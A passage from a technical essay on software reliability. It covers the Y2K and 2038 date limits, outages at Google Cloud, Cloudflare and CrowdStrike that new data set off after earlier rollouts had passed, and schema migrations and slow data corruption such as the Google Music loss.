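The cheaper repair was windowing, which kept the two-digit years and added a rule for guessing the century. A common rule read 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. On 1 January 2020, a program using this rule would jump back to 1920, so the repair only postponed the fault.

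Malik (2020) quotes a *New Scientist* estimate that 80% of the computers fixed in 1999 used windowing. *The Pull of the Present* (2020) recounts that in January 2020, thousands of cash registers made by the Polish firm Novitus could not print receipts. Aite-Novarica's *Considering the Y2K Problem—Again* describes a large insurer whose first bills of the year went out with dates a century old. New York's parking meters also stopped taking credit cards, but windowing may not have been the cause. The city's explanation, quoted in Sophos' *Is the Y2K bug alive after all?*, was that the payment software "was configured to end" then, which could mean an ordinary expiry date.

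More of these failures may follow, because some programmers chose 2030 as the cut-off. The US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), also warned about systems that exchange two-digit years but use different cut-offs. If one company's window ends in 2019 and another's in 2029, the first company's software reads the year 25 as 1925 and the second's reads it as 2025.

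### Working to a fixed date

Companies listed all their systems and devices, decided which mattered most, then repaired and tested those. Most aimed to finish by December 1998, a year early. The list alone was a large task. One oil company, for example, had more than 40,000 microprocessors on its offshore platforms. Thomas, who led the consulting firm Deloitte's international work on Y2K, once asked 60 IT directors at a large British group about their key systems. None was confident that they could rebuild them without introducing errors, typically because programmers had kept undocumented changes in their own folders and then left.

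Much of the pressure came from auditors. By 1997 most audit firms had warned clients that auditors might be unable to approve their accounts without evidence that critical systems would work. Engineers tested many systems by setting the clock forward. When they did this at the Millennium Dome in London, error messages scrolled off the screen faster than anyone could read them.

The US government ran a coordination centre with about 200 staff on the night, and its emergency agency had 800 people on duty. Many companies kept extra staff on site, ready to switch to manual operation. They also had some warning, because most computers with the fault would fail at midnight local time. Midnight reached New Zealand 18 hours before New York, so the countries furthest east acted as an unplanned canary group.

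### What it cost and what broke

The Senate committee collected most of the estimates below. The last comes from the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which the United Nations sponsored and the World Bank funded.

| Who made the estimate | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| US Office of Management and Budget | US federal government | $8.34 billion |
| US Commerce Department | US government and business | about $100 billion |
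| International Data Corporation, a research firm | United States; world | $134 billion; $320 billion |
| Gartner, a research firm | United States | $150–225 billion |
| A *Newsweek* journalist | World | $500 billion |
| International Y2K Cooperation Center | Private companies worldwide | $200 billion |

The figures differ so much partly because nobody agreed on a method. Many organisations assumed a cost of one dollar per line of code, although automated tools eventually cut this to a few pennies. Some of the spending would have happened anyway, because companies were bringing forward purchases of new equipment.

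Hundreds of failures came to light, most of them small. A bank fault delayed $50 million in Medicare payments by a day, 800 slot machines shut down in Delaware, and about 900 families in South Korea lost their heating. Faulty repairs caused some of these failures. Thomas reports that one repair left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours.

In the most serious case he describes, software in nine British hospitals miscalculated pregnant women's dates of birth from January 2000, and more than 150 women received wrong results from screening for Down's syndrome. Some women at high risk were told that they needed no further tests. The fault went undetected until a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with the condition.

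### The preparedness paradox

When a repair prevents a failure, the result looks the same as if the fault had been harmless. People who see only that result tend to conclude that the danger was exaggerated, which is known as the preparedness paradox.

Suppose someone in 1999 thinks it equally likely that the bug is serious or trivial. They expect a quiet New Year with 95% probability if the bug is serious but well repaired, and with certainty if it is trivial. After a quiet New Year, the probability that the bug was serious should fall only from 50% to

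0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 1) ≈ 49%.

The lack of serious failures in well-prepared organisations is therefore almost no evidence for or against the need for preparation. Better evidence comes from places that did not prepare and from the faults that engineers found in testing.

There is a case that most of the money spent on Y2K was wasted. The economist John Quiggin, one of the few public sceptics before 2000, points out in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999 and that Italian repairs covered only critical systems. Eastern Europe did almost nothing. Neither Italy nor Eastern Europe had serious trouble, and nor did the small businesses and schools that had ignored the problem. Many organisations also began their 2000 financial year during 1999, without any reported failure of a critical system.

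Quiggin argues that most organisations should have waited and repaired whatever broke, a policy called "fix on failure". Managers had little reason to choose it. If they skipped the repairs and something failed, they risked blame and lawsuits, but nobody would sue them for spending too much.

Anderson (1999) reached a similar view in *The Millennium Bug* three weeks before 1 January 2000, so hindsight could not have influenced him. He was a computer security researcher at Cambridge University, which had surveyed all the systems in its 150 or so departments, institutes and colleges. These treat patients, run particle accelerators and house students. The university had to replace several laboratory instruments, two electronic door systems and three burglar alarms, but Anderson found no fault that would have seriously harmed its operations if ignored. For example, if an electronic lock failed,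 staff could fit a metal one in half an hour.

Engineers saw some of the faults happen, which supports the case that the year 2000 repair work was necessary. In 1998 a Swedish utility set the clocks on its reactor's computers to 1 January 2000, and the computers shut the reactor down. Britain's defence ministry discovered that its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired. About a tenth of Visa's card machines could not handle cards that expired after 1999.

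Defenders also say that late starters fared well because by 1999 the tools were fast and cheap, suppliers had corrected their products, and earlier work had shown which kinds of equipment were safe. Anderson found, for example, that the university's expensive equipment, including its magnetic resonance scanners, would have failed without software patches, which the manufacturers had supplied. Other owners of the same scanners could presumably get the same patches, however little they had spent on Y2K.

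Quiggin replies that this contradicts the original warnings, which said that each organisation had to check vast numbers of individual devices. He adds that if countries could rely on other people's work, Australia should have done so too. His first point is a good argument against the more alarming predictions. The second is reasonable advice for one country, but if every country had waited, nobody would have written the patches.

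The two sides also disagree about how little the late starters spent. Thomas reproduces estimates for 1999 of about $195 per telephone line in the United States and $97 in Italy, so Italy's spending was still substantial, at about half the American rate. Bulgaria is a better example for the sceptics, at $2 against Sweden's $318 on the Cooperation Center's similar index. But telephone lines are a crude measure of how many computers depend on dates, and countries did not report all their failures. The Senate committee found 32 countries that had officially reported none, although reliable news services had described many there. According to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*, the committee's chairman attributed some of the silence to embarrassment.

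An organisation could have measured directly what its year-2000 spending prevented by keeping a copy of its unrepaired software, running it on isolated machines with the date set to 2000, and recording what failed, how much harm followed and how long the repair took. Comparisons between countries would need records of which systems had received suppliers' patches.

The food company Kraft did part of this. It tested 832 controllers in its factories and found that about 83 used dates and 4% of those, or about three, had faults. Any of the three could have stopped a production line, because Kraft has to destroy food if it cannot confirm that it was cooked properly. Few organisations published even this much. In *Y2K*, written 25 years later, Quiggin notes that there was almost no serious peer-reviewed research on the costs and benefits. The main surviving assessments come from people with a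 stake in the answer. Thomas had sold Y2K services, the Senate committee was judging a programme it had promoted, and Quiggin had publicly predicted that little would happen.

The disagreement is narrower than it looks. Quiggin accepts that critical systems needed a vigorous repair effort, and the Cooperation Center concluded that equipment with built-in chips posed serious risks in only a small number of situations. The remaining dispute is about the money spent on everything else, and the sceptics are probably right about a good deal of it. But fix on failure works only if people notice the failure and can undo the harm, and neither was true of the Down's syndrome tests.

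### The 2038 limit

Many older systems store the time as a signed 32-bit count of the seconds since the start of 1970. One bit records whether the number is negative, so the largest possible value is

2³¹ − 1 = 2,147,483,647.

The count reaches this value at 03:14:07 UTC on 19 January 2038. One second later it overflows to −2,147,483,648, which the computer reads as 20:45:52 UTC on 13 December 1901. Because the count follows UTC, every affected clock will overflow at the same instant, so New York will not have the 18 hours of warning it had in 2000, when midnight reached other time zones first.

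In 2000 the Senate committee expected 2038 to cause no pervasive problems, partly because Y2K had made engineers more aware of such dates. It could not have foreseen how many routers, meters and machines would later run Linux on 32-bit chips.

Software that calculates future dates will fail earlier, by however far it looks ahead:

| What the software calculates | When it first passes the limit |
|---|---|
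| End of a 30-year mortgage | January 2008 |
| End of a 10-year certificate | January 2028 |
| Renewal date of a one-year contract | January 2037 |
| End of a 47-day website certificate | December 2037 |

Anderson had seen the same pattern with Y2K. In 1986 he worked for a bank that was installing accounting software with two-digit years. His manager warned that 180-day deposits would fail 180 days before the millennium, then 90-day deposits, and finally ordinary accounts. In late December 1999, some British card machines began rejecting cards because they looked four working days ahead, and retailers claimed to have lost $5 million in sales.

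The 2038 limit has already caused failures. Some administrators of AOLserver, a web server program, had set a database time limit of a billion seconds, intending it never to expire. On 13 May 2006 the current time plus a billion seconds exceeded the 32-bit maximum, and the servers began to crash.

These early failures are warnings to anyone who investigates them. A bank whose ten-year calculations break in January 2028 still has ten years before its clocks fail. A device that only records the current time has no such early failure.

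### Exchange, 1 January 2022

A program can exceed the same limit without counting seconds. Exchange Server is Microsoft's email software, which many organisations run on their own machines. It scans messages for malware with an engine that receives frequent updates, which Microsoft numbered by date. The first update of 2022 was numbered 2201010001, for year 22, month 01, day 01 and a four-digit serial number.

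NetSec.News' *Patch Released to Fix Year 2022 Bug in Microsoft Exchange* explains that the software tried to store this number as a signed 32-bit value. Read as a date in the same format, the maximum, 2147483647, would be day 48 of month 47 of 2021. Every real date in 2021 therefore fitted, and no date in 2022 did:

2,201,010,001 − 2,147,483,647 = 53,526,354 too many.

The engine crashed while checking the number, and messages piled up in queues because Exchange was waiting for the scan. Microsoft's *Email stuck in queue starting from 2022/1/1 00:01:00 UTC+0* describes the fault as affecting all Exchange servers that customers ran themselves. Administrators could get email moving again by switching off the scanning, but they then lost its protection. Microsoft later published a repair that each customer had to apply, according to its *Email Stuck in Exchange On-premises Transport Queues*.

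The repair moved the engine to a new series of numbers beginning 2112330001, which reads as 33 December 2021. Like windowing, this postponed the problem without removing the limit, and Microsoft put a permanent fix in later updates. Setting a test server's clock to 2022 would probably not have revealed the fault, because the number came from Microsoft's update file, not the server's clock. Sending the first 2022 update to a few servers would probably have exposed the fault within minutes.

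### Moving to 64-bit time

A signed 64-bit count of seconds will not overflow for about 292 billion years. Ordinary modern PCs and servers already use one for their clocks, so the remaining work is on 32-bit machines and stored data.

Switching a 32-bit machine to 64-bit time requires rebuilding programs together with the libraries they depend on, as well as changing the clock. If a program uses 64-bit times and its library uses 32-bit ones, each misreads the other's data. The Linux kernel has supported 64-bit time on 32-bit machines since 2020, and the C library most Linux programs depend on has supported it since 2021. Linux distributions, which package this software for users, then had to rebuild thousands of programs. Ubuntu switched its version for 32-bit ARM chips in 2024. Debian 13, released in August 2025, uses 64-bit time on every type of processor except 32-bit PCs. Debian kept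 the old format there because people mainly use the 32-bit PC version to run old programs, which the change would break.

Some data formats still stop at 2038, even on 64-bit computers. Linux's traditional login records have room for only a 32-bit time, so Debian 13 replaced the tools that read them. Disks in ext4, a common Linux format, can store dates up to 2446, but some older and smaller ones reserve too little space for each file's record and stop at 2038. In the database MySQL, the widely used TIMESTAMP type still ends at 03:14:07 on 19 January 2038. In 2024, its close relative MariaDB postponed the type's limit to 2106 by giving up negative numbers.

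Embedded devices, such as industrial controllers and meters, are harder to repair. Many have 32-bit chips, stay in service for decades and rarely receive updates. A controller installed in 2026 with an expected life of 15 years should still be running in 2038. Manufacturers can avoid the problem in new products by using current tools, but nobody has a reliable count of the vulnerable devices already in use.

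Some of these devices could fail before 2038 if someone tampers with their clocks. In September 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that a fuel-tank monitoring system made by Dover Fueling Solutions mishandles times beyond the 2038 limit. An attacker who could change its clock might cause login errors and disable the system.

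## Faults that pass rollout and fail when later data arrives

Exchange stopped delivering email at New Year 2022 because a new data file set off a fault that was already in the program, which had worked until then. Several of the largest cloud outages since 2024 followed a similar course. Engineers released code carefully, but nothing used its faulty part during the rollout. Later, new data or a new setting made that part run on machines all over the world at once.

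### Why the canary passes

Suppose the shop from the canary example adds code for vouchers with an expiry date, and the code crashes if the date is missing. The shop has not issued any such vouchers yet. Each request in the earlier release had a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting the fault, but here the chance is zero, so the release passes every stage however many requests the canary handles.

A month later, someone in marketing creates the first voucher and leaves the date blank. The database copies it to every server within seconds, and every checkout that loads the voucher list crashes. The staged rollout missed the fault because it covered only the code, which was harmless without the voucher.

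Companies send data out this fast because customers expect a setting to work as soon as they save it, and because security firms want to block a new attack before it spreads. Valid data can also cause an outage. Rockwell's *Summary of June 8 outage* traces the 2021 failure of Fastly, a network similar to Cloudflare's, to a hidden bug that a customer's valid settings change set off. Fastly noticed within a minute but needed 49 minutes to get 95% of its network back to normal.

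### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

Before a Google Cloud service acts on a program's request, a system named Service Control checks that the program has permission and is within its quota, the limit on how much of the service it may use. Each region has its own copy of Service Control, which reads the permission and quota rules from a regional database. Google copies these rules between regions almost instantly to manage quotas worldwide, so an error in them reaches every regional database.

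Google's incident report, reproduced in full in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), traces the fault to a quota check that Google added to Service Control on 29 May and released region by region. The check ran only if a stored policy required it, and none did during the rollout. Its code could not handle a missing value. The check had a "red button" that could switch it off, but no feature flag, which would have let engineers turn it on for a few projects or regions at a time.

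Hochstein (2025), in *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up*, compares such code to a land mine that nobody steps on during the rollout. Two weeks later, this happened:

1. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change with unintended blank fields entered the regional databases.
2. Within seconds, the databases had copied it around the world.
3. Service Control read the policy in each region, and the new code tried to use a value that was not there. The program crashed.
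4. When the program restarted, it read the same policy and crashed again.

Engineers were investigating within two minutes and knew the cause within ten. The red button was ready after about 25 minutes and had reached every region after 40. Detection was about as fast as it can be, but it did not limit the blast radius because the policy had reached every region before anyone could react.

Smaller regions recovered first. In the largest, such as us-central1 in the United States, many copies of Service Control restarted together and overloaded the database table they all read. Programs can avoid this with randomised exponential backoff, in which a program waits for a random time after each failure and the longest possible wait doubles with every attempt. If 1,000 copies fail together and each tries again after exactly one second, the database gets 1,000 requests at the same moment, every second.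 If each instead picks a random moment in a window that has grown to 64 seconds, the database gets about 16 requests a second. Service Control did not use this method, so engineers had to slow the restarts and send some of the traffic to other databases.

Google says us-central1 took up to 2 hours 40 minutes to recover. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* adds this to the first 40 minutes, but Google probably counted from the start of the outage. ThousandEyes' *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (2025), based on the company's own measurements, gives the official end as 20:49 UTC, about three hours after the policy change. Some Google products did not fully recover until the evening.

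The outage spread to companies that depended on Google, including Spotify, Shopify and OpenAI. Cloudflare lost many of its own services for 2 hours 28 minutes because a storage system those services relied on kept part of its data with an outside cloud provider (Cloudflare, 2025). Google's public status page was down too, so Google posted its first notice about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers ran their monitoring on Google Cloud and lost it during the outage.

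ThousandEyes's tests of Fitbit got a mixture of timeouts, errors and normal responses, while its tests of Spotify consistently got permission-denied errors. ThousandEyes infers that some copies of Service Control did not crash on the blank fields but interpreted them to mean that the user had no permissions. Google reported only crashes, so this is an outsider's guess. If it is right, preventing the crash would not have been enough to keep those services working.

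### Cloudflare's resolver, 14 July 2025

Cloudflare runs a free public DNS resolver at 1.1.1.1, which it announces by anycast from data centres around the world. It also sells services that must stay within particular regions, so for each service it keeps a "topology", a list of the data centres that should announce the service's addresses.

On 6 June 2025, engineers prepared the topology for a future regional service and accidentally included the resolver's address blocks. The new service was not in use, so the mistake changed no routes and set off no alarms for 38 days, according to Cloudflare (2025).

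On 14 July, engineers attached an offline test location to the same unused service. The change looked harmless, but it made the system refresh route settings worldwide. The system now treated the resolver's addresses as part of a service whose only location was offline, so Cloudflare's data centres withdrew their routes to 1.1.1.1.

The change went in at 21:48 UTC, traffic began to fall at 21:52, and alarms sounded at 22:01. At 21:54, the Indian carrier Tata Communications started announcing one of the missing address blocks, which looked like a hijack. ThousandEyes (2025) and Cloudflare both concluded that Tata's announcement did not cause the outage; the withdrawal had only made it visible.

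Engineers restored the old configuration at 22:20, which brought back about 77% of the traffic. By then, about 23% of the servers had automatically removed the resolver's addresses from their own settings. Cloudflare's tool for restoring those settings normally works through each location over several hours to avoid causing new faults. This staging slowed the repair, although the original change had not been staged. Engineers tested the repair in a few places and then sped it up, and traffic was normal at 22:54, 62 minutes after it began to fall.

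Several engineers had reviewed the release, but it went through an older system that sends its lists of locations to every data centre at once. Cloudflare was already moving to a newer system that can release such changes gradually, and was running both.

Most people who reached the resolver by its domain name, using encrypted web requests, noticed little because the name led to different addresses. The fault harmed people whose devices were set to use the numerical address.

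### A file, a switch and a detection rule

The other three outages had quite different triggers: a file that software generated automatically, an off switch, and a routine security update.

On 18 November 2025, the newer version of Cloudflare's proxy, the program that handles customers' web traffic, crashed when it tried to read a file that Cloudflare's systems produced every five minutes. The file lists the features, about 60 characteristics of a web request, that a model uses to score how likely the request is to come from an automated program, or bot. Engineers were gradually changing the permissions in the database that produced the list, and on the machines with the new permissions, the query returned duplicate entries (Cloudflare, 2025). The duplicates pushed the file past 200 features, the most that the software on the web servers had room for.

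Cloudflare also says the file doubled in size, but doubling would bring 60 features to only about 120, so its account does not explain all of the growth. *Brief thoughts on the recent Cloudflare outage* (2025), a post on Surfing Complexity, the blog where Hochstein writes, classifies the failure as saturation, which happens when part of a system reaches a limit.

The database change was staged, but by database machine and not by user. Each new file went to the whole network, so a file from one changed machine could harm every customer who depended on the scoring. Suppose 10% of the database machines had the new permissions and each file came from a machine picked at random. The chance of at least one bad file among the 12 produced in an hour would be

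1 − 0.9^12 ≈ 72%.

The gradual rollout also made the cause harder to find. Good and bad files alternated, so the network failed, recovered and failed again, and engineers suspected an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which ran on other companies' machines, happened to go down at the same time, which strengthened the suspicion. The first errors came at about 11:20 UTC, and engineers restored most traffic by 14:30 with an older copy of the file.

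On 5 December, 17 days later, Cloudflare was protecting customers against a newly published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. Cloudflare's servers hold part of each request in memory while they check it for attacks. Engineers began raising this amount in stages from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. They noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the larger size, so they turned it off, since nobody needed it at the time.

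The off switch used a different system, which reaches every server within seconds. Cloudflare had used this switch several times in earlier incidents, but never on a rule whose action is to "execute" another set of rules (Cloudflare, 2025). The code correctly skipped the rule, then tried to read the results that the rule would have produced. This bug was many years old. It caused a 25-minute outage for websites that used both the older proxy and Cloudflare's standard set of security rules. Those websites carried about 28% of the company's web traffic.

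An off switch caused Cloudflare's December outage, though Google had used one to end an outage in June. Hochstein has long conjectured that most major incidents in reliable systems involve either an attempt to fix something minor or a part whose purpose is reliability. He could not tell whether Google's outage fitted this conjecture, but Cloudflare's fits it well. After November, Cloudflare had begun to roll out such settings in stages but had not finished the work, and Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) notes that fixing even known risks takes time.

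CrowdStrike's failure of 19 July 2024 came from a mismatch between two numbers. The company's security program, called a sensor, runs inside the Windows kernel, so a crash there takes down the whole computer. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways of updating the sensor. New sensor software goes first to the company's own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. New detection rules, which are data that the sensor reads, went to all customers at once.

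Sensor version 7.11, released on 28 February 2024, could watch for attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs communicate. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the rules for detecting these attacks had 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Every rule in the tests had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the last field, so the sensor never tried to read the missing value. The four rules that CrowdStrike released in March and April worked for the same reason.

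On 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which checked field 21 for a specific value. An automatic validator approved that rule because the validator was also built to expect 21 values from the sensor. The sensor then read past the end of its list, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the rule after 78 minutes. According to The Stack, the rule had crashed more than 8.5 million Windows machines, and it took until 29 July to get about 99% of the sensors back online.

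| Outage | What the company staged | What went everywhere at once | Trigger | How long the fault lay dormant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | The new quota check | Quota policies | A policy with blank fields | 14 days |
| Cloudflare's resolver, July 2025 | Nothing | Lists of addresses and locations | A test location for an unused service | 38 days |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | The database permissions | The feature file | More than 200 features in the file | Not published |
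| Cloudflare, December 2025 | The larger memory limit | The off switch | The first use of the switch on an "execute" rule | Many years |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | The sensor software | Detection rules | The first rule to use field 21 | 142 days |

### A rollout tests only the paths that run

A path is one route through a program's instructions, and the data determines which path runs. Running a new version on many servers or for many days is therefore weak evidence about a path that no data has reached. CrowdStrike had thousands of customers, and four earlier rules had worked, but it had no evidence about field 21.

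Engineers can check whether a rollout has tested new code by counting how often each new path runs during the bake time. A path that never runs has not been tested, even if the servers look healthy. Amazon's rule that a release must handle a minimum number of requests could apply to each new path separately. Google's quota check would then have failed its health gate because it never ran during the rollout, and someone would have had to create a policy that used it or knowingly accept the risk.

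This works only for paths that engineers know are new. In December, the faulty path at Cloudflare was old code, and no release in progress would have prompted anyone to count it.

### What the remedies would have caught

Google says in its report that a feature flag would have exposed the fault in staging. Hochstein asks how Google can know this, since the same code ran in production for two weeks without failing. His doubt is reasonable, because if engineers had turned the flag on region by region while no policy used the feature, every step would have passed, as the rollout did. A correctly completed test policy might have passed too, because the crash happened only when fields were blank. The flag would have helped if it had still been on in only a few regions when the bad policy arrived, because the other regions would have ignored that policy. So a flag would probably have reduced the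 harm, but it would have prevented the outage only if somebody had also tested with bad data.

Flags would have helped little in the other four outages. Changing a flag can also trigger a fault, as happened with Cloudflare's off switch.

Fuzzing finds faults by feeding a program many random or malformed inputs and recording which ones crash it. It would very likely have caught Google's fault, because a blank field is one of the first things a fuzzer tries. It would also have found the November fault if the fuzzer had run feature files of different lengths through the new proxy.

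CrowdStrike's rule was well formed, so a fuzzer would have had to vary valid rules to find the fault. If it had generated rules at random, with an even chance of a wildcard in each field, one test would have had a 50% chance of exposing it, and ten tests would have had a 1 in 1,024 chance of missing it. CrowdStrike's release tests already included fuzzing, and its certification tests used the rule files that were current at the time. These tests missed the fault, probably because they did not vary the contents of field 21. Since the outage, CrowdStrike has fuzzed this type of rule and added tests that put a specific value in every field.

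A short systematic test would have been better than random inputs for the December fault. Cloudflare names four typical actions for a rule (block, log, skip and execute), so testing each with the switch on and off takes eight cases, one of which would have crashed. Fuzzing would not have found the resolver fault, because the software followed its lists exactly.

Staging data like code would have caught the most faults. Google's policy crashed Service Control almost as soon as it arrived, so sending it to one region and waiting ten minutes would have confined the outage to that region. CrowdStrike's rule crashed computers just as quickly, and a canary group of a few thousand would have revealed the fault. The November file and the December switch would also have failed at the first stage. This works only if the company stages the data that triggers the fault. Staging Cloudflare's resolver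 change of 6 June would have revealed no problem, because the change did nothing until July.

Staging the July change would have worked only if the health gate used the right signal. If one data centre withdraws its routes to the resolver, anycast sends its users to the next one, where they get normal answers. A gate that counted errors would therefore have missed the fault, while one that measured traffic at each site would have detected a drop to almost zero.

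Staging also means that regions hold different data for a while, which is a real problem for permissions. If a company revokes a former employee's access and the change takes six hours to reach the last region, the old access still works there for six hours. Google now intends to copy data between regions gradually, even when the business needs it copied quickly. Hochstein wonders whether a future outage will come from regions that hold different versions of the data. For most data other than permissions, a delay of minutes would have been enough in these cases, because all the faults appeared soon after the trigger arrived. Azure Front Door's crash in October 2025 also came within minutes, but after the change had passed every health check.

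The remaining remedy is to write programs that survive bad input. CrowdStrike's sensor now checks that a value exists before reading it. With that check, one rule would have failed instead of computers crashing worldwide. In December, Cloudflare's newer proxy handled the same switch without trouble because it is written in Rust, which makes that type of mistake hard to make. Rust did not prevent the newer proxy's failure in November, when the code detected the oversized file and stopped the program instead of handling the error.

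A program that doesn't crash on bad data can still handle requests wrongly. In November, Cloudflare's older proxy kept running when it received the oversized file but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so customers who had told Cloudflare to block bots turned away real people. A gate that only counted errors would have missed this. Cloudflare later concluded that the software should have fallen back on a safe set of default features, which would have made bot detection only somewhat less accurate. By 2026, Cloudflare's first choice in such a failure was to keep the previous working configuration, and its second was to let traffic through unscored.

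Google plans to have Service Control keep serving requests when a check fails. This is sensible for quotas, since at worst some customers use more than their share for an hour. It is riskier for permissions, where an outage may be better than serving a request without the check and possibly showing private data to a stranger.

Nothing crashed in the resolver outage, so error handling would not have prevented it. A check on 6 June that rejected any address block listed under two services would have, if Cloudflare never needs to list a block twice. A check on 14 July could have compared the planned routes with the current ones and rejected the change, because it was meant for an unused service but removed a busy address from every data centre.

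## Schema migrations and slow data corruption

Google's quota policy and CrowdStrike's detection rule each crashed the program that read it. When a program damages stored data, usually nothing crashes, and the damage remains after engineers replace the program.

A canary release runs two versions of a program side by side, which is easy because each server has its own copy. But the servers share a database. If the shop from the canary example runs a new version on 1% of its servers, those servers still read and write the same tables as the other 99%. A table's schema is the list of its columns and the type of value each can hold. A change to the schema, called a schema migration, takes effect for every version at once.

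Suppose the shop stores customer names in a column called Name, and the new version needs separate FirstName and LastName columns. If an engineer replaces the column in one step, the 99% of servers still running the old version will look for a column that no longer exists. If the engineer releases the new version first, the canary will look for columns that do not exist yet.

### Expand and contract

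Microsoft's *Advocating for Uptime* (2026) uses the same change to explain expand and contract. Engineers first add to the schema until it works with both versions of the program, and remove the old part only when nothing uses it. The list below gives Microsoft's six phases and adds a comparison (step 4) that the payments company Stripe used in a similar migration.

1. **Add the new form.** Engineers add empty FirstName and LastName columns, which the old version ignores.
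2. **Write both.** A new version of the program writes every new or changed name to all three columns, but still reads Name.
3. **Copy the old rows.** A background job, called a backfill, splits the existing names. One huge update could block other work, so Microsoft's example handles 1,000 rows at a time. Ten million customers make 10,000 batches, which take about 83 minutes at two batches a second.
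4. **Compare.** The program reads both forms, reports any difference, and goes on using the old one.
5. **Switch reads.** The program starts using the new columns and still writes all three.
6. **Stop writing the old form.** Name stays in the table but no longer changes.
7. **Remove the old form.** Engineers delete the Name column.

The order matters. If the backfill ran before step 2, anyone who registered between the two would have no name in the new columns.

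Stripe moved its customers' subscriptions into a separate table so that one customer could have several. Willison's *Online migrations at scale* summarises the method as writing to both tables, moving the reads to the new table, then moving the writes, and finally removing the old data. According to danielavornic's *4-Phase Migrations (Dual Writing)*, Stripe used an open-source tool from GitHub to read both tables and flag any mismatch before switching.

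Read literally, Microsoft's sample code for step 2 builds Name from the first and last names already stored before it saves the new ones. A new customer would get a blank Name, and a customer who changed from Ann Smith to Ann Jones would remain Ann Smith in that column. Every write would succeed, so a health gate that counts errors would pass the release, but a comparison would flag both customers.

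Comparisons can miss errors too. The sample backfill cuts each name at the first space, so Mary Ann Evans gets the first name Mary and the last name Ann Evans. Joining the two gives back the original name, so a check that compares the joined name with Name will pass. Microsoft warns that real names are messy and that the split needs its own validation. Keleher, in *Backfills should fail in minutes, not days*, advises running a large backfill on a subset of the data first, which would let someone read the results.

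| Step | Can a canary test it? | Does a rollback lose data? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Add the new form | No, all servers share the table | No |
| 2. Write both | Yes | No |
| 3. Copy the old rows | Partly, on a subset of rows | No, Name is untouched |
| 4. Compare | Yes | No |
| 5. Switch reads | Yes | No, Name is still up to date |
| 6. Stop writing the old form | Partly, since failed writes show but outdated values do not | **Yes, Name lacks every later change** |
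| 7. Remove the old form | No | Yes, Name is gone |

A rollback starts to lose data at step 6, one step before the one Microsoft calls irreversible. If engineers return to the old version a week after step 6, it will show old names for customers who changed theirs that week, and no names for customers who joined. Engineers can prevent this by filling Name from the other two columns before they roll back, but many migrations discard information that nobody can reconstruct.

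A canary would catch one common mistake at step 6. If the Name column requires a value, the database will reject every new customer once the program stops supplying one, as a reader pointed out to Microsoft. But a canary would miss a quarterly report that still reads Name, which would print outdated names after step 6 and fail at its first run after step 7, up to three months later. Engineers should therefore wait between the two steps for at least as long as the longest cycle of anything that reads the table. Microsoft suggests searching the database's record of recent queries for remaining users of the column. It advises against blocking access to see who complains, because that causes an outage.

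### The lock that stops the table

Step 1 only adds two empty columns, but it can make a table unusable. Databases use locks to stop operations from interfering with each other. In PostgreSQL, a query that only reads a table takes the weakest lock, which conflicts only with the strongest, ACCESS EXCLUSIVE. Many forms of ALTER TABLE, the command that changes a schema, need ACCESS EXCLUSIVE, according to TU Wien's copy of the PostgreSQL manual.

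ALTER TABLE therefore has to wait until every running query on the table finishes, and all later queries queue behind it. Xata's *Schema changes and the Postgres lock queue* shows that writes queue as well as reads. The Build's *All your GUCs in a row* describes a change that needs 11 milliseconds but waits behind a report started twenty minutes earlier. If the shop's customer table gets 500 queries a second and a report like that has ten minutes left to run, 300,000 queries will arrive before it finishes. The database would run out of connections long before then.

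A rehearsal on a test database would not reveal the problem, because nobody is running a long report there. The remedy is to set lock_timeout to, say, two seconds, so that the command gives up if it cannot get its lock in that time. The queue then clears at once. About 1,000 of the shop's queries will have waited up to two seconds, and the engineers' tools can retry the command later.

Shopify's *Swappable migration backends in Rails* (2025) explains that the company, which hosts online shops, cannot risk running schema changes directly in production, so it uses online migration tools. These tools typically build a second copy of the table with the new schema, keep it in sync with the original, and swap the two at the end.

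### Damage that begins at once and surfaces weeks later

A migration that writes wrong values does harm from its first minute, but detection can take weeks because the damage to each record goes unnoticed until someone looks at it. *Data Integrity*, a chapter in Google's book on running reliable services, reviews 19 efforts to recover lost data. Software bugs that deleted data or broke the links between records were the most common cause of the losses that users noticed. The hardest cases involved slow, low-level damage that people discovered weeks or months after the release.

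Replit, which hosts programming projects, easily reverted a bad release, but then had to repair corrupt data that it had been saving for months. The corruption prevented some projects from loading.

A larger case occurred at Google Music, which stored people's songs online. When users deleted songs, Google had to delete its copies too, and it rewrote the job that did this because the service was growing fast. In the first stage of the rollout, on 6 February 2012, the new job removed the records that describe the songs. Nothing seemed wrong, so Google let it go on to remove the audio.

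On 6 March a user complained that the player was skipping tracks that used to work. The next day an engineer found that the deletion job had removed the reference to the audio file from a track's record. A count on 8 March showed about 600,000 lost references and 21,000 affected users. The detection delay was 29 days.

The job ran in stages, and later stages assumed that earlier ones had finished. As the data grew, the stages took longer, and changes made for speed left less time between them. Occasionally a stage started too soon and deleted files it should have kept. The job handled most files correctly, so a small test would probably have passed.

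Google had backups of 436,223 of the lost tracks on tapes in off-site storage. Trucks brought more than 5,000 tapes to a data centre, and the tracks were available again on 13 March. The job had deleted about 161,000 others, more than a quarter of the total, before any backup ran. Most of those were purchased or promotional tracks, which Google replaced from the store's own copies. It instructed the affected users' apps to upload the rest again, which took more than a week.

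### Processors that compute wrong answers

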